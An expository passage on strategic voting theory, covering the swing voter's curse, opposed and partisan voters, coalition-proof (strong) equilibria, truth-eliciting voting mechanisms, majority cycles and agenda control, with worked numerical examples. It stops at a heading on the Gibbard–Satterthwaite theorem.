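Honest agents cannot cancel opposed agents in this way. A partisan's vote is easy to offset because everyone knows in advance what it will be. If the two partisans are replaced with two opposed agents that vote against their own signals, the opposed votes favour neither option on average. A tie among the other six agents is then equally likely in both states, so an honest agent still does best by following its signal. Accuracy is 0.698. If the opposed agents know the true state, accuracy falls to 0.528, but the honest agents' best reply is the same. The group could count the opposed agents' votes in reverse, but those agents would then vote with their signals.

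### The swing voter's curse

In the group of seven, an honest agent who votes to cancel a partisan's vote wastes a signal. If some honest agents have no signal, they can cancel partisan votes without wasting one. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) analyses elections in which some voters know the state and others know only the prior, and shows that poorly informed voters may prefer to abstain even when voting is no burden.

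The opening example has no partisans. Voters choose between a status quo and an alternative that is either expensive or cheap. They all want the status quo if the alternative is expensive, and the prior probability that it is expensive is 0.9. At least one voter knows the true cost, but nobody knows how many do.

Suppose that every uninformed voter follows the prior and votes for the status quo. An uninformed voter can then be pivotal only if somebody has voted for the alternative. Only informed voters would do so, and only if the alternative is cheap, so the uninformed voter should vote for it too. But if all the uninformed voters did this, each would want to switch back to the status quo. They can avoid this problem by abstaining and leaving the decision to the informed voters. Once the others abstain, an uninformed voter can affect the result only by opposing a single informed voter.

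The general model adds partisans for each option. The remaining voters are independents, who want the option that matches the state. Each voter has the same chance of learning the state, and those who don't learn it know only the prior. Everyone knows the expected share of each type but not the actual numbers. Partisans vote for their favourite and informed independents vote for the right option, so only the uninformed independents have a difficult choice.

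Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that an uninformed independent who is indifferent between voting for one option and voting for the other strictly prefers to abstain. They call this the swing voter's curse. Informed independents always vote for the right option, so the wrong option is more likely to be one vote behind than the right one. An uninformed vote is therefore more likely to change the outcome in favor of the wrong option. Fey and Kim (2000), in a comment also titled *The Swing Voter's Curse*, identified an error in the published proof and supplied a correct one.

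In a group of six, one agent is a partisan for Accept, three honest agents have signals that are right 70% of the time, and two honest agents have no signal. One of the agents without a signal votes Reject to cancel the partisan's vote. If the other abstains, the three signals decide the outcome, and the group is right 78.4% of the time. If it votes for either option, that falls to 72.1%. The extra vote changes the outcome only when its option is one vote behind. The leading option is right 70% of the time in that case, and the extra vote creates a tie that is settled by a coin flip.

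In large elections, uninformed independents first offset the partisans and then abstain. Let D be the difference between the shares of the two partisan groups, I the share of independents and q the probability of learning the state. The fraction of uninformed independents who vote for the option with fewer partisans approaches

D / (I × (1 − q))

and the rest abstain. Feddersen and Pesendorfer illustrate this with an electorate in which 36% are partisans for the status quo, 28% are partisans for the alternative and 36% are independents, a tenth of whom know the state. Uninformed independents make up 32.4% of the electorate. A quarter of them vote for the alternative, which makes up the partisan gap of eight points, and the others abstain. Abstainers amount to 24% of the electorate. The informed independents, only 3.6% of the electorate, then decide the election.

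The prior does not appear in the formula. In a large electorate, an uninformed independent may therefore vote for an option it thinks is probably wrong. If the partisan gap is too wide for the uninformed independents to close, they all vote for the weaker side instead of abstaining.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that, as the electorate grows, the result almost always matches the informed majority decision, the option most voters would choose if they knew the state. If one partisan group outnumbers the other partisans and the independents combined, the informed majority decision is that group's favourite, so this result doesn't protect honest voters against a partisan majority.

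### A laboratory test

*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) tested whether people follow this reasoning. Fifty-six Princeton students voted in groups of seven on which of two jars the experimenters had selected. Both jars held six white balls and two coloured ones, red in the first jar and yellow in the second. Each student privately drew one ball. A coloured ball revealed the jar and a white ball revealed nothing, so each student had a one-in-four chance of being informed.

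The students could vote for either jar or abstain. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority chose the right jar and 5 cents if it chose the wrong one. A computer played the partisans and cast zero, two or four votes for the first jar. The students knew how many votes it cast. Each student played thirty rounds, ten with each number of computer votes, and the groups changed after every round. In two of the four sessions, each jar was equally likely to be the right one. In the other two, the first jar had a 5/9 probability of being right.

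All 422 informed decisions followed the signal. The table gives the behaviour of students who drew a white ball, next to the equilibrium prediction.

| Probability of first jar | Computer votes for first jar | Predicted votes for second jar | Actual votes for second jar | Votes for first jar | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 91% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 36% | 43% | 6% | 51% |
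| 1/2 | 4 | 76% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| 5/9 | 0 | 0% | 7% | 20% | 73% |
| 5/9 | 2 | 33% | 30% | 6% | 63% |
| 5/9 | 4 | 73% | 58% | 4% | 38% |

According to a rival theory, people vote when they feel confident about the right answer and otherwise abstain. It predicts that students with a white ball abstain when the jars are equally likely and sometimes vote for the first jar when that jar is more likely, regardless of how the computer votes. But the students voted more often for the second jar as the number of computer votes for the first jar rose, even when the first jar was more likely. The rival theory fit the results best when the computer cast no votes and the first jar was more likely. In that case, 20% of uninformed students voted for the first jar, though most of these votes came from one of the two sessions.

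In groups this small, cancelling the computer's votes makes the group much more accurate. When the jars are equally likely and the computer casts four votes, the group would be right about 52% of the time if all uninformed students abstained, because the second jar would almost never win. If uninformed students vote for the second jar at the predicted rate, the group is right about 85% of the time, compared with 93% when the computer casts no votes.

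The students' mistakes sometimes led their group to the wrong choice. When the computer cast no votes and exactly one student was informed, the group should always have been right, because everyone else should have abstained. Groups were right 87.5% of the time when the jars were equally likely and 75% of the time when they were not. Once there were computer votes to cancel, some students always voted for the second jar, while others abstained throughout. The published version, *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), concludes that students only partly offset the computer votes but that group results stayed close to the theory.

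The students had an easy version of the problem because they knew exactly how many partisan votes there would be and for which jar, and they all had the same goal. In practice, an honest agent may have to guess the number and direction of partisan votes, and the other voters' goals, from past votes.

### Different thresholds, shared direction

Colleagues with a shifted threshold do less harm than partisans because they also respond to what a tie implies.

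In a group of five agents with signals of accuracy 0.7, two are cautious and have the 75% threshold from the earlier example. Each cautious agent would always vote Reject if the other four followed their signals. But if one of them already always votes Reject, a tie among the other four votes tells the second that the remaining three agents have seen two high signals and one low one. Adding a high signal of its own makes high risk 84% likely, so the second cautious agent votes Accept after a high signal. In one equilibrium, therefore, only one cautious agent always votes Reject and the other four agents follow their signals, which gives a group accuracy of 0.784. If the two were partisans for Reject, both would always vote Reject, and the best reply of the three honest agents would give an accuracy of only 0.70.

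A similar result holds in large electorates. *Information Frictions and Opposed Political Interests* (Heese, 2022) describes the central finding of a 1997 paper by Feddersen and Pesendorfer, that in every equilibrium of a large election, the outcome is the same as if voters knew the state. Voters in that model can differ in how much evidence they need before they prefer an option, but evidence for an option never makes any of them want it less.

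Heese notes that Bhattacharya later proved the same result for a broad class of "monotone" preferences. Preferences are monotone in this sense if the share of voters who want Accept rises as high risk becomes more likely. Some voters may switch away from Accept, as long as more voters switch to it at every step.

An honest majority is not enough to satisfy this condition. Suppose that 60% of voters are honest but cautious and want Accept only when the probability of high risk is above 0.8. The other 40% are opposed and want Accept only when that probability is below 0.5. As the probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of voters who want Accept drops from 40% to zero, and it climbs to 60% only after the probability passes 0.8. The honest majority would win in both states if voters knew the state, but the theorem no longer guarantees this when they have only private signals.

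The guarantee also assumes that voters get their signals without effort. In Heese's model, voters choose how precise a signal to acquire, and a more precise signal takes more effort. A large election then has an equilibrium in which the side that acquires more information in total wins, even if it is the minority. In an example with 31 voters, the majority gets its preferred option 65% of the time when both sides have equal stakes, but 21% of the time when the minority's stakes are four times as high. With a different cost function, under which small amounts of information take less effort, the same change in stakes lowers the majority's success rate only from 86% to 75%. Multiplying an agent's utility by ten can therefore change how hard it works to get a better signal, even though it doesn't change how the agent votes on a given signal.

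### Opposed voters in a large electorate

Kim and Fey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences*, added opposed voters to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1996 model. One of their real-world examples is an open primary, in which supporters of a rival party can vote for the least qualified candidate. They divide the independents into "matchers" (honest agents), who want the option that matches the state, and "nonmatchers" (opposed agents), who want the other one.

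In terms of the pandemic vote, they assume low risk is the more likely state, honest agents outnumber opposed ones, and partisans for Reject outnumber partisans for Accept. As in the 1996 model, each agent learns the true state with probability q and may abstain.

Uninformed honest agents still suffer the swing voter's curse. Informed honest agents and informed opposed agents vote for different options, but the honest ones outnumber the opposed ones, so on balance the informed votes favour the right option. An uninformed honest agent who is indifferent between Accept and Reject therefore prefers to abstain and leave the decision to the informed agents.

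Uninformed opposed agents have the reverse incentive. If they abstained, the informed agents would probably reach the decision that the opposed agents don't want. An indifferent opposed agent therefore strictly prefers to vote, even though it doesn't know which option to support. In the group of six above, an uninformed vote for either option lowered accuracy from 0.784 to 0.721, which helps an opposed agent as much as it hurts an honest one.

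Honest agents now have two groups to offset, the surplus of partisans for Reject and the uninformed opposed agents. Kim and Fey show that the result may differ from the informed majority decision. Let r and a be the shares of partisans for Reject and for Accept, h the share of honest agents and o the share of opposed agents. An equilibrium that fails in this way exists in large electorates if

h − o < r − a < (1 − q) × o

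The left inequality means that the opposed agents and the partisans for Reject together form a majority, so most voters would want Reject in the high-risk state if they knew the state. The right inequality means that the uninformed opposed agents outnumber the partisans' surplus. If these agents all vote Accept, Accept can win in the high-risk state, even though they would vote Reject if they knew the state.

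In one of Kim and Fey's numerical examples, a tenth of the agents are informed and both inequalities hold. The table shows two equilibria for that electorate when the risk is high.

| Group | Share of electorate | Wants | Vote in the failing equilibrium | Vote in the other equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisans for Reject | 30% | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Partisans for Accept | 1% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
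| Informed honest | 3.5% | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Uninformed honest | 31.5% | Accept | 5% vote Reject, 95% abstain | Accept |
| Informed opposed | 3.4% | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Uninformed opposed | 30.6% | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Reject against Accept | | 64 to 36 | 35.0 to 35.1 | 64 to 36 |

In the failing equilibrium, Accept wins although 64% of the electorate would prefer Reject. The dissatisfied share can come arbitrarily close to two-thirds but cannot exceed it. It approaches that limit when honest agents, opposed agents and partisans for Reject each make up about a third of the electorate, with almost no partisans for Accept and very few informed agents.

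Kim and Fey describe this as a failure because the election does not follow the informed majority, but the honest agents still get what they want, since Accept is the right option when the risk is high. In the other equilibrium, Reject wins in both states, which matches the informed majority decision but is wrong for the honest agents whenever the risk is high. When voters have different goals, an election can therefore follow the informed majority without reaching the decision the honest agents prefer, or the reverse.

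The failure occurs only in the less likely state, and a moderate amount of information prevents it. In the example, it disappears once more than about 15% of agents know the state. It also disappears if the two partisan groups are close enough in size. The result holds in the limit of very large electorates, and the winning margin in the example is only 0.1% of the electorate. With these vote shares, the outcome would be close to random with ten thousand voters and reliable only with several million.

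In the failing equilibrium, no uninformed opposed agent gains by changing its vote alone. But if all of them switched from Accept to Reject together, Reject would win in both states. They would get what they want when the risk is high and lose nothing when it is low, since Reject already wins then.

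## Coalitions of opposed voters and the loss of equilibrium

Kim and Fey's failing equilibrium is stable only as long as each opposed agent considers changing its vote alone, which is a weak test in a large group. With 101 agents in the baseline, one vote changes the result about once in 77,000 decisions, so a single agent has almost nothing to gain or lose by changing its strategy. A coalition can change the result much more often. If 29 of the 101 agents agree in advance to vote Accept regardless of their signals, and the other 72 follow theirs, Accept wins about half the time when the risk is low, compared with almost never if all 101 follow their signals.

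### Strong and approximate strong equilibrium

A strong equilibrium is a strategy profile that no coalition has reason to leave. Most results for large groups use an approximate version with a tolerance ε. A profile is an ε-strong equilibrium if, when all other agents keep their strategies, no coalition can change its own so that every member does at least as well and at least one gains more than ε. Members plan the change before they receive their signals, so they compare expected utilities and do not pool their evidence.

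Some members of a coalition may neither gain nor lose by deviating. Han and colleagues give an example with a partisan for Accept, a partisan for Reject and an honest agent. If the partisans vote for their favourites, their votes cancel out and the honest agent decides. With baseline signals, the group is right 70% of the time, and no agent can gain by changing only its own vote. But if all three follow their signals, the group is right 78.4% of the time. The honest agent gains, and the partisans lose nothing because each option still wins half the time. The original profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one.

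This plan would be hard to enforce. If the other two follow their signals, the partisan for Accept can raise Accept's chance of winning from 50% to 71% by always voting for it. Strong equilibrium doesn't account for members deviating from their own coalition's plan, so it can overstate the threat from coalitions whose members have different goals. This objection applies less to a coalition of opposed agents, who all want the same thing.

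An exact strong equilibrium may not exist even without opposed agents. Han and colleagues prove this with a family of examples. The smallest has five agents and signals that are right 80% of the time. Two agents are partisans for Accept and one is a partisan for Reject, but all three slightly prefer decisions that match the state. The other two want the right option and consider a wrong Accept slightly worse than a wrong Reject.

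If one partisan for Accept follows its signal, the votes of the other two partisans cancel out. The outcome then depends on the majority of three signals, and the group is right 89.6% of the time. But that partisan does better by always voting Accept. Accept then needs only one more vote, so one of the two non-partisans does better by always voting Reject. The outcome now depends on a single signal, and the group is right 80% of the time. The partisan and the two non-partisans all gain by returning together to the first arrangement. Every other profile also gives some coalition a reason to deviate.

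### Groups with partisans but no opposed agents

In the five-agent example, accuracy never gets close to one, so there is always room for agents to gain. In large groups with enough non-partisans, accuracy can approach one. Han and colleagues hold the share of each type fixed as the group grows, and assume that neither group of partisans can decide the vote alone, that partisans always vote for their favourites, and that every agent values Accept more when the risk is high. Under these assumptions, a sequence of profiles reaches the informed majority decision with a probability approaching one if and only if its profiles are ε-strong equilibria with ε approaching zero. They also prove that such a sequence always exists.

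Half of the proof shows that an accurate profile is stable. Non-partisans already get what they want almost every time, so they have almost nothing to gain. A coalition can't contain partisans from both sides, because a substantial gain for one side is a loss for the other. Partisans from one side can't achieve anything by themselves, because they already vote for their favourite.

The other half shows that an inaccurate profile is unstable, because the non-partisans can switch together to an accurate one. In one example, 20% of agents are partisans for Accept, 30% are partisans for Reject and 50% are non-partisans, and Accept needs 60% of the votes. An agent sees a high signal with probability 0.75 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. If the non-partisans follow their signals, Accept gets only 57.5% of the votes when the risk is high, so a large group almost always chooses Reject. If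 they instead vote Accept after 96% of high signals and half of low ones, Accept gets 62.3% when the risk is high and 49.6% when it is low. The group is then almost always right in both states, an improvement no single agent could have made alone.

Strong equilibrium can also be easier to satisfy than Nash equilibrium in large groups, because it allows small gains from deviating. In the earlier example with signals of 0.9 and 0.4, following one's signal is not an exact Nash equilibrium, because a pivotal agent should vote Reject. But a group of 101 that follows its signals is already right about 99% of the time, so no coalition can raise accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

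For smaller groups, Han and colleagues give an explicit bound. If utilities are whole numbers from 0 to B, a profile is an ε-strong equilibrium with

ε = 2B(B + 1) × probability of missing the informed majority decision

With utilities of up to 8, as in one of the paper's examples, the factor is 144. A 1% chance of error then gives an ε of 1.44, which is a weak guarantee on a scale of 8, so the bound is useful only when errors are very rare.

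### The majority's most robust strategy

This equivalence fails when agents are opposed. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) studies large groups with only two types of agents, who want different options in every state. In its example, landlords, who want higher rents, and tenants, who want lower ones, vote on a housing tax that may raise or lower rents. In the terms of the pandemic vote, suppose the honest agents are the majority, making up a share α of the group. The informed majority decision is then the right decision.

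The honest agents don't know how the opposed agents will vote, so they need a margin in both states. In each state, some share of the honest agents' votes goes to the right option. Their most robust strategy makes the lower of these two shares as large as possible. Let M be the value of the lower share under this strategy.

Suppose an agent sees a high signal with probability 0.75 if the risk is high and 0.5 if it is low. If the honest agents follow their signals, 75% of their votes are right in the high-risk state but only 50% in the low-risk state, which leaves no margin above half. They do better if they always vote Reject after a low signal and vote Accept after only 80% of high signals. The share of right votes is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% when the risk is high and 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% when it is low, so M is 0.6.

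The general formula follows from the same balance. Let a and b be the probabilities of a high signal in the high-risk and low-risk states, and let x be the fraction of high signals after which honest agents vote Accept. The share of right votes is ax if the risk is high and 1 − bx if it is low. A larger x raises one and lowers the other, so the best x makes them equal, which gives x = 1/(a + b). Hence

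M = a / (a + b) if a + b ≥ 1

M = (1 − b) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b)) if a + b ≤ 1

The second line covers cases where low signals are more common than high ones. The honest agents then always vote Accept after a high signal and sometimes after a low one.

### The block vote and the chase

If the opposed agents voted against their signals, the honest agents' margin would outweigh theirs in both states, because the opposed agents are a minority. They do better by giving up on one state. If they all vote Reject, they concede the low-risk state, where they want Accept, but all their votes count toward Reject in the high-risk state. They don't need evidence about the state to do this, but they do need to agree on which option to support.

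Against such a block, the right option can count only on the honest agents' votes, which make up a share αM of the total. It is safe in both states if αM exceeds one half, so the honest agents' share must satisfy

α > 1 / (2M)

With M = 0.6, the majority must exceed 83.3%. Deng and colleagues prove that above this threshold, every profile in which the honest agents use their most robust strategy is a strong equilibrium in the limit of a large group, and every strong equilibrium leads to the right decision. At or below the threshold, when at least one in six agents belongs to the opposed minority, no strong equilibrium exists.

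The table shows expected vote counts for a group of 1,000 agents, 800 honest and 200 opposed. An option needs more than 500 votes to win.

| Honest agents vote Accept after | Opposed agents vote | Accept votes, high risk | Accept votes, low risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of high signals | Reject | 480 | 320 | Wrong if the risk is high |
| All high signals | Reject | 600 | 400 | Right in both states |
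| All high signals | Accept | 800 | 600 | Wrong if the risk is low |
| 60% of high signals | Accept | 560 | 440 | Right in both states |
| 60% of high signals | Reject | 360 | 240 | Wrong if the risk is high |

In the first row, the honest agents use their most robust strategy but still lose to the block in one state. They recover by voting Accept more often, but the opposed agents then switch to Accept and win in the low-risk state. The honest agents respond by voting Accept less often, and the opposed agents switch back to Reject. After the last row, the honest agents return to following all their signals, and the cycle repeats from the second row.

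The proof shows that when α is at or below the threshold, every profile gives one side a reason to deviate. If the group sometimes decides wrongly, the honest agents can correct this. As many of them as there are opposed agents vote to cancel the opposed votes. For example, if the opposed agents vote Accept after 30% of high signals, these agents do so after 70%. The remaining honest agents then decide the outcome with their most robust strategy. If the group always decides correctly, the opposed agents can vote as a bloc and win in one state. No strong equilibrium therefore exists. The gains from deviating also don't shrink as the group grows, so there is no approximate equilibrium with a very small ε either.

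The group still has an ordinary Nash equilibrium, as does every finite game in which agents may randomise, but it no longer has a profile that is safe from coalitions. The theory therefore doesn't predict how the group will vote, and a real group would not necessarily go through the cycle in the table.

Below the threshold, any strategy the honest agents use fails in one of the states against at least one of the two block votes. If the opposed agents secretly toss a coin to choose between the block votes, and both states are equally likely, a large group therefore decides wrongly at least a quarter of the time, however the honest agents vote.

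Partisans can't do this, because they always favor the same option. If the 200 agents in the table were partisans for Reject, the second row would be stable, since the honest agents get the right decision in both states and the partisans can't do better by changing their votes. A block of opposed agents is dangerous because the honest agents must prepare for it to vote for either option.

Opposed and honest agents may nevertheless all benefit from changing their votes together. They want different options in each state, but one side may care most about the high-risk state and the other about the low-risk state. In an example from Deng and colleagues, there are two honest agents and one opposed agent, with the same signals and equally likely states. Each honest agent gets 1 from a right decision if the risk is high and 5 if it is low, while the opposed agent gets 5 from a wrong decision if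 the risk is high and 1 if it is low. If all three stop following their signals and instead vote Accept at random with probability 1/3, Accept wins less often in both states. Each honest agent's expected utility rises by 0.31 and the opposed agent's by about 1.3. Deng and colleagues therefore had to rule out mixed coalitions too, and they show that none can form in a large group above the threshold if the honest agents use their most robust strategy.

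The threshold is sharp only in the limit of large groups. In a group of 101 with the same signals, ten opposed agents are well below the threshold of one in six. But if they all vote Accept and the honest agents use their most robust strategy, the group still decides wrongly about 19% of the time when the risk is low, because the expected margin is only about four votes and chance often overturns it.

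### Moving the threshold instead of the votes

When signals are lopsided, majority rule forces the honest agents to ignore some of their evidence. In the example, high signals make up 75% of the total in one state and 50% in the other, a difference of 25 percentage points. The honest agents ignore a fifth of their high signals so that their share of Accept votes is above 50% in one state (60%) and below it in the other (40%). This reduces the difference to 20 points, so a smaller block can overcome it.

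Deng and colleagues propose a mechanism that moves the line instead. Each agent reports its type, its signal and a cutoff for the share of low signals. The mechanism takes the more common type as the majority and the median of the reported cutoffs as the group's cutoff. If the share of agents reporting a low signal is above the cutoff, it concludes that the risk is low, and otherwise that it is high. It then selects the option that the majority type wants in that state. The correct cutoff is

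(1 − b) / (1 + a − b)

which is 0.4 in the example. Agents may find this number hard to work out, so Deng and colleagues show how to derive it from easier questions about how likely each state is and what signals others have received.

Opposed agents are a minority, so they can't change the majority type or the median. They can only lie about their signals. Suppose they make up 18% of the group. If they all report low signals when the risk is high, the reported share of low signals is 0.82 × 0.25 + 0.18 = 38.5%, which is below the cutoff. If they all report high signals when the risk is low, the reported share of low signals is 0.82 × 0.5 = 41%, which is above it. The mechanism makes the right decision in both cases, although majority rule has no strong equilibrium with this many opposed agents.

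Truthful reporting is an approximate strong equilibrium in large groups if α exceeds 1/(1 + a − b), which is 80% here. The table compares the two limits for signals from earlier examples.

| High signal if risk is high, if low | M | Opposed share must be below: majority rule | Opposed share must be below: mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.70 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 0.69 | 27.8% | 33.3% |
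| 0.75, 0.5 | 0.60 | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.57 | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The mechanism makes no difference in the first row, because signals that are equally reliable in both states already fall on opposite sides of 50%. If the designer knows which type is the majority and how the signals are distributed, a different quota works as well as the questionnaire. In the 0.75 and 0.5 example, requiring 60% of the votes for Accept would let the honest agents follow their signals.

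### Asking voters what they expect others to say

The mechanism builds on one in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021), which also asks voters for both information and preferences. The paper gives the example of a university department deciding whether to hire a candidate. Each member chooses one of four answers: definitely accept, definitely reject, more inclined to accept after the interview, or more inclined to reject after it. Members who choose either of the last two also predict what percentage of the department will choose one of the two answers that favour the candidate.

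If more than half of the members definitely want the same option, that option wins. Otherwise the mechanism compares the actual percentage of favourable answers with the median prediction, and accepts the candidate if the percentage is higher. It counts the prediction of anyone who definitely wants to accept as 0%, and of anyone who definitely wants to reject as 100%.

The comparison works even if most signals are misleading. In the pandemic example, 80% of agents see a high signal if the risk is high and 60% if it is low. If there are no partisans and the two states are equally likely, an agent with a high signal expects 71% of the group to have high signals, and one with a low signal expects 67%. In a large group, the true percentage is near 80 if the risk is high, which is above both predictions, and near 60 if it is low, which is below both. The designer doesn't need to know any of these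 numbers.

Partisans have no reason to lie. A partisan for Accept, for example, wants as many favourable answers and as low a median prediction as possible, and answering truthfully is already the most it can do towards both. Honest agents almost always get the right decision. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that truthful answers are an approximate strong equilibrium, with an ε that shrinks exponentially as the group grows. The proof requires all agents to know the share of each type, and Schoenebeck and Tao show that no mechanism can give a comparable guarantee without this assumption.

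Their result covers partisans on both sides and agents who want the option that matches the state, but not opposed agents, because it requires every agent to value Accept more in the high state than in the low one. Deng and colleagues show that the mechanism can fail in the 0.75 and 0.5 example if 16% of agents are opposed. If the risk is high and all the opposed agents claim to have seen low signals, 37% of reports are low. Honest agents with high signals predict 35% and make up 63% of the group, so the median prediction is 35%, and the mechanism wrongly classifies the risk as low. The cutoff of 40% in Deng and colleagues' version avoids this mistake.

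### A limit for all anonymous mechanisms

Deng and colleagues also prove that below a majority share of 1/(1 + a − b), no anonymous mechanism can guarantee the right decision in a strong equilibrium where agents of the same type use the same strategy. A mechanism is anonymous if its result does not depend on who sends which report. The theorem applies when signals are equally reliable in both states and an agent's truthful report depends only on its type and signal, not on how strong its preferences are.

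The proof constructs two situations that the mechanism can't distinguish but that require different decisions. With the baseline signals, for example, if the risk is high in a group of 1,000 with 714 honest agents, about 500 honest agents have high signals and 214 have low ones. If the 286 opposed agents all pose as honest agents with low signals, the mechanism receives about 500 high reports and 500 low ones. If the risk is low and the opposed agents all pose as honest agents with high signals, it again receives about 500 of each. However the mechanism decides an even split, one of the two lies has a good chance of producing the wrong decision.

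The theorem does not cover every mechanism. A group that can identify its opposed members can use a non-anonymous mechanism that ignores their reports. A mechanism could also use information other than current reports, such as each agent's past accuracy. Deng and colleagues leave open what happens in groups that contain both opposed agents and partisans.

### When only small coalitions can form

All of these limits assume that the whole opposed minority can act together. In practice, agents may be able to coordinate only with a few others they trust. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a k-strong equilibrium as a profile from which no coalition of at most k agents gains by deviating. With k = 1 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and with k equal to the size of the group it is a strong equilibrium. In distributed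 computing, k-resilience limits coalition size in a similar way.

The definition has two versions. In the first, a coalition deviates if its members expect, before they see their signals, to gain on average. In the second, it deviates only if no member expects to lose after any signal they might receive. The second version assumes more cautious agents, so it allows more profiles as equilibria. In a large group, opposed agents who can succeed by voting as a block will still deviate under the second version, because their block vote changes the result in only one state and always in their favour.

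*Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* applies the first version to honest and opposed agents under majority rule. It gives an exact formula for the largest coalition, as a share of the group, that an equilibrium that reaches the right decision can withstand. The table shows this limit for two sets of signals.

| Honest share | Opposed share | Limit with signals of 0.7 and 0.3 | Limit with signals of 0.75 and 0.5 |
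|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | None | None |
| 80% | 20% | None | 16.7% |
| 70% | 30% | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| 60% | 40% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 51% | 49% | 10.2% | 6.4% |

With 800 honest agents, 200 opposed agents and the 0.75 and 0.5 signals, all the opposed agents vote Reject in equilibrium. The honest agents vote Accept after slightly more than 83% of their high signals. If the risk is high, Accept gets just over 500 votes, and the opposed agents can't reduce this number because none of them votes Accept. If the risk is low, Accept gets about 333 votes, so about 167 opposed agents would need to switch to Accept together to win. If no more than 166 can coordinate, the group keeps making the right decision.

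The limit stays at 16.7% as the honest share falls from 83% to 67%. With fewer honest agents, more votes go to Reject automatically, so the honest agents can vote Accept after more of their high signals. This better use of evidence exactly offsets their smaller number. At 67%, they already follow every signal and can't adjust further, so the limit falls if their share drops below that.

As the honest share approaches one half, the limit approaches (a − b)/4, not zero. Even a bare majority can therefore get its way if the opposed minority is poorly organised. In this range, the opposed agents split their votes between the two options in equilibrium, so a small coalition can add only a limited number of votes to either side.

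The formula assumes that no agent uses a strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another. This rules out, for example, an honest agent that tosses a coin after every signal. The formula also holds only for large groups, because its limit is a fixed percentage of the group. In a group of a million with a 51% honest majority and the 0.75 and 0.5 signals, the limit is about 64,000 agents. In a committee of eleven with six honest members, it is less than one agent, so the result gives no assurance against even one deviator.

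## Votes over three or more options and over numbers

All the failures so far arose in votes between two options, among agents that did not know the state of the world. If agents do know it, each can do no better under majority rule than vote for the option it prefers. This is no longer guaranteed with three or more options. Even agents that know all the facts and wish each other no harm may then gain by voting against their preferences, and the group may have no stable choice.

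### Majority cycles

Suppose three agents rank three options as follows.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each agent's ranking is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes this as Condorcet's paradox. The group has no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote.

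A cycle also rules out a strong equilibrium under plurality rule, where each agent names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Whichever option wins, two of the three agents prefer the same alternative and can switch to it together. *Manipulation and Strategic Voting* (Meir, 2016) attributes to Sertel and Sanver the general result that, with an odd number of voters, the options that can win in a strong equilibrium are exactly the Condorcet winners.

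### Who controls the order of votes

Committees often vote on two options at a time and put the winner against the next option. If the agents above vote for whichever option they prefer in each pair, the option that enters last wins. For example, A beats B and then loses to C. A chair that wants C can get it by introducing it last.

Agents that look ahead vote differently. They see that in the final vote A would lose to C but B would beat C, so the first vote is in effect a choice between C and B. Agent 1 prefers B to C, so it votes for B over its favourite, A, and B wins. A chair that expects this can still get C by putting A last in the voting order, and each of the three options wins under some order.

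*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four policies. Three voters rank them z, w, x, y; x, y, z, w; and y, z, w, x. An agenda setter, who makes the proposals, ranks them w, x, y, z, and policy z is in force at the start. If the voters don't look ahead, the setter proposes y, then x, then w, and each passes two to one. The group ends up with w, although all three voters prefer the original policy, z.

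If the setter must fix the list of proposals in advance and the voters look ahead, the best it can get is x. Ali and colleagues show that the setter gets w again if it can instead choose each proposal after seeing the previous result. With three rounds, accepting y in the first round eventually leads to w, while rejecting it leads to x. A majority prefers w to x, so y passes, and the next two proposals pass for the same reason.

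Given enough rounds, such a setter always gets its favourite policy if and only if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues find that this condition almost always holds for policies with three or more dimensions and typically fails with one or two. A setter can therefore gain by bundling separate issues into one package. It also needs a final deadline, because its power is severely limited when decisions can be reopened indefinitely.

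McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that when options vary in several dimensions, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. However, Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that moving a group towards the centre of its members' preferences is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre.

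With a short list of options, cycles are fairly rare. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) puts the probability of a cycle at one in sixteen for three options and a very large electorate, if every division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of elections had an option that beat all others, and another 8% had one that tied with at least one other but lost to none. For rankings of cities, only 37% had an option that beat all others. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) reports that cycles in real votes were much more common in smaller groups.

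Even without a cycle, an agent can sometimes gain by voting against its own preferences. Suppose agent 3 ranks C, B, A instead, which makes B the Condorcet winner. The group votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C. If agent 3 votes for A, its least favourite, A wins the first vote and then loses to C, agent 3's favourite. Agent 1 can prevent this by looking ahead and voting for B in the first vote.

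### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

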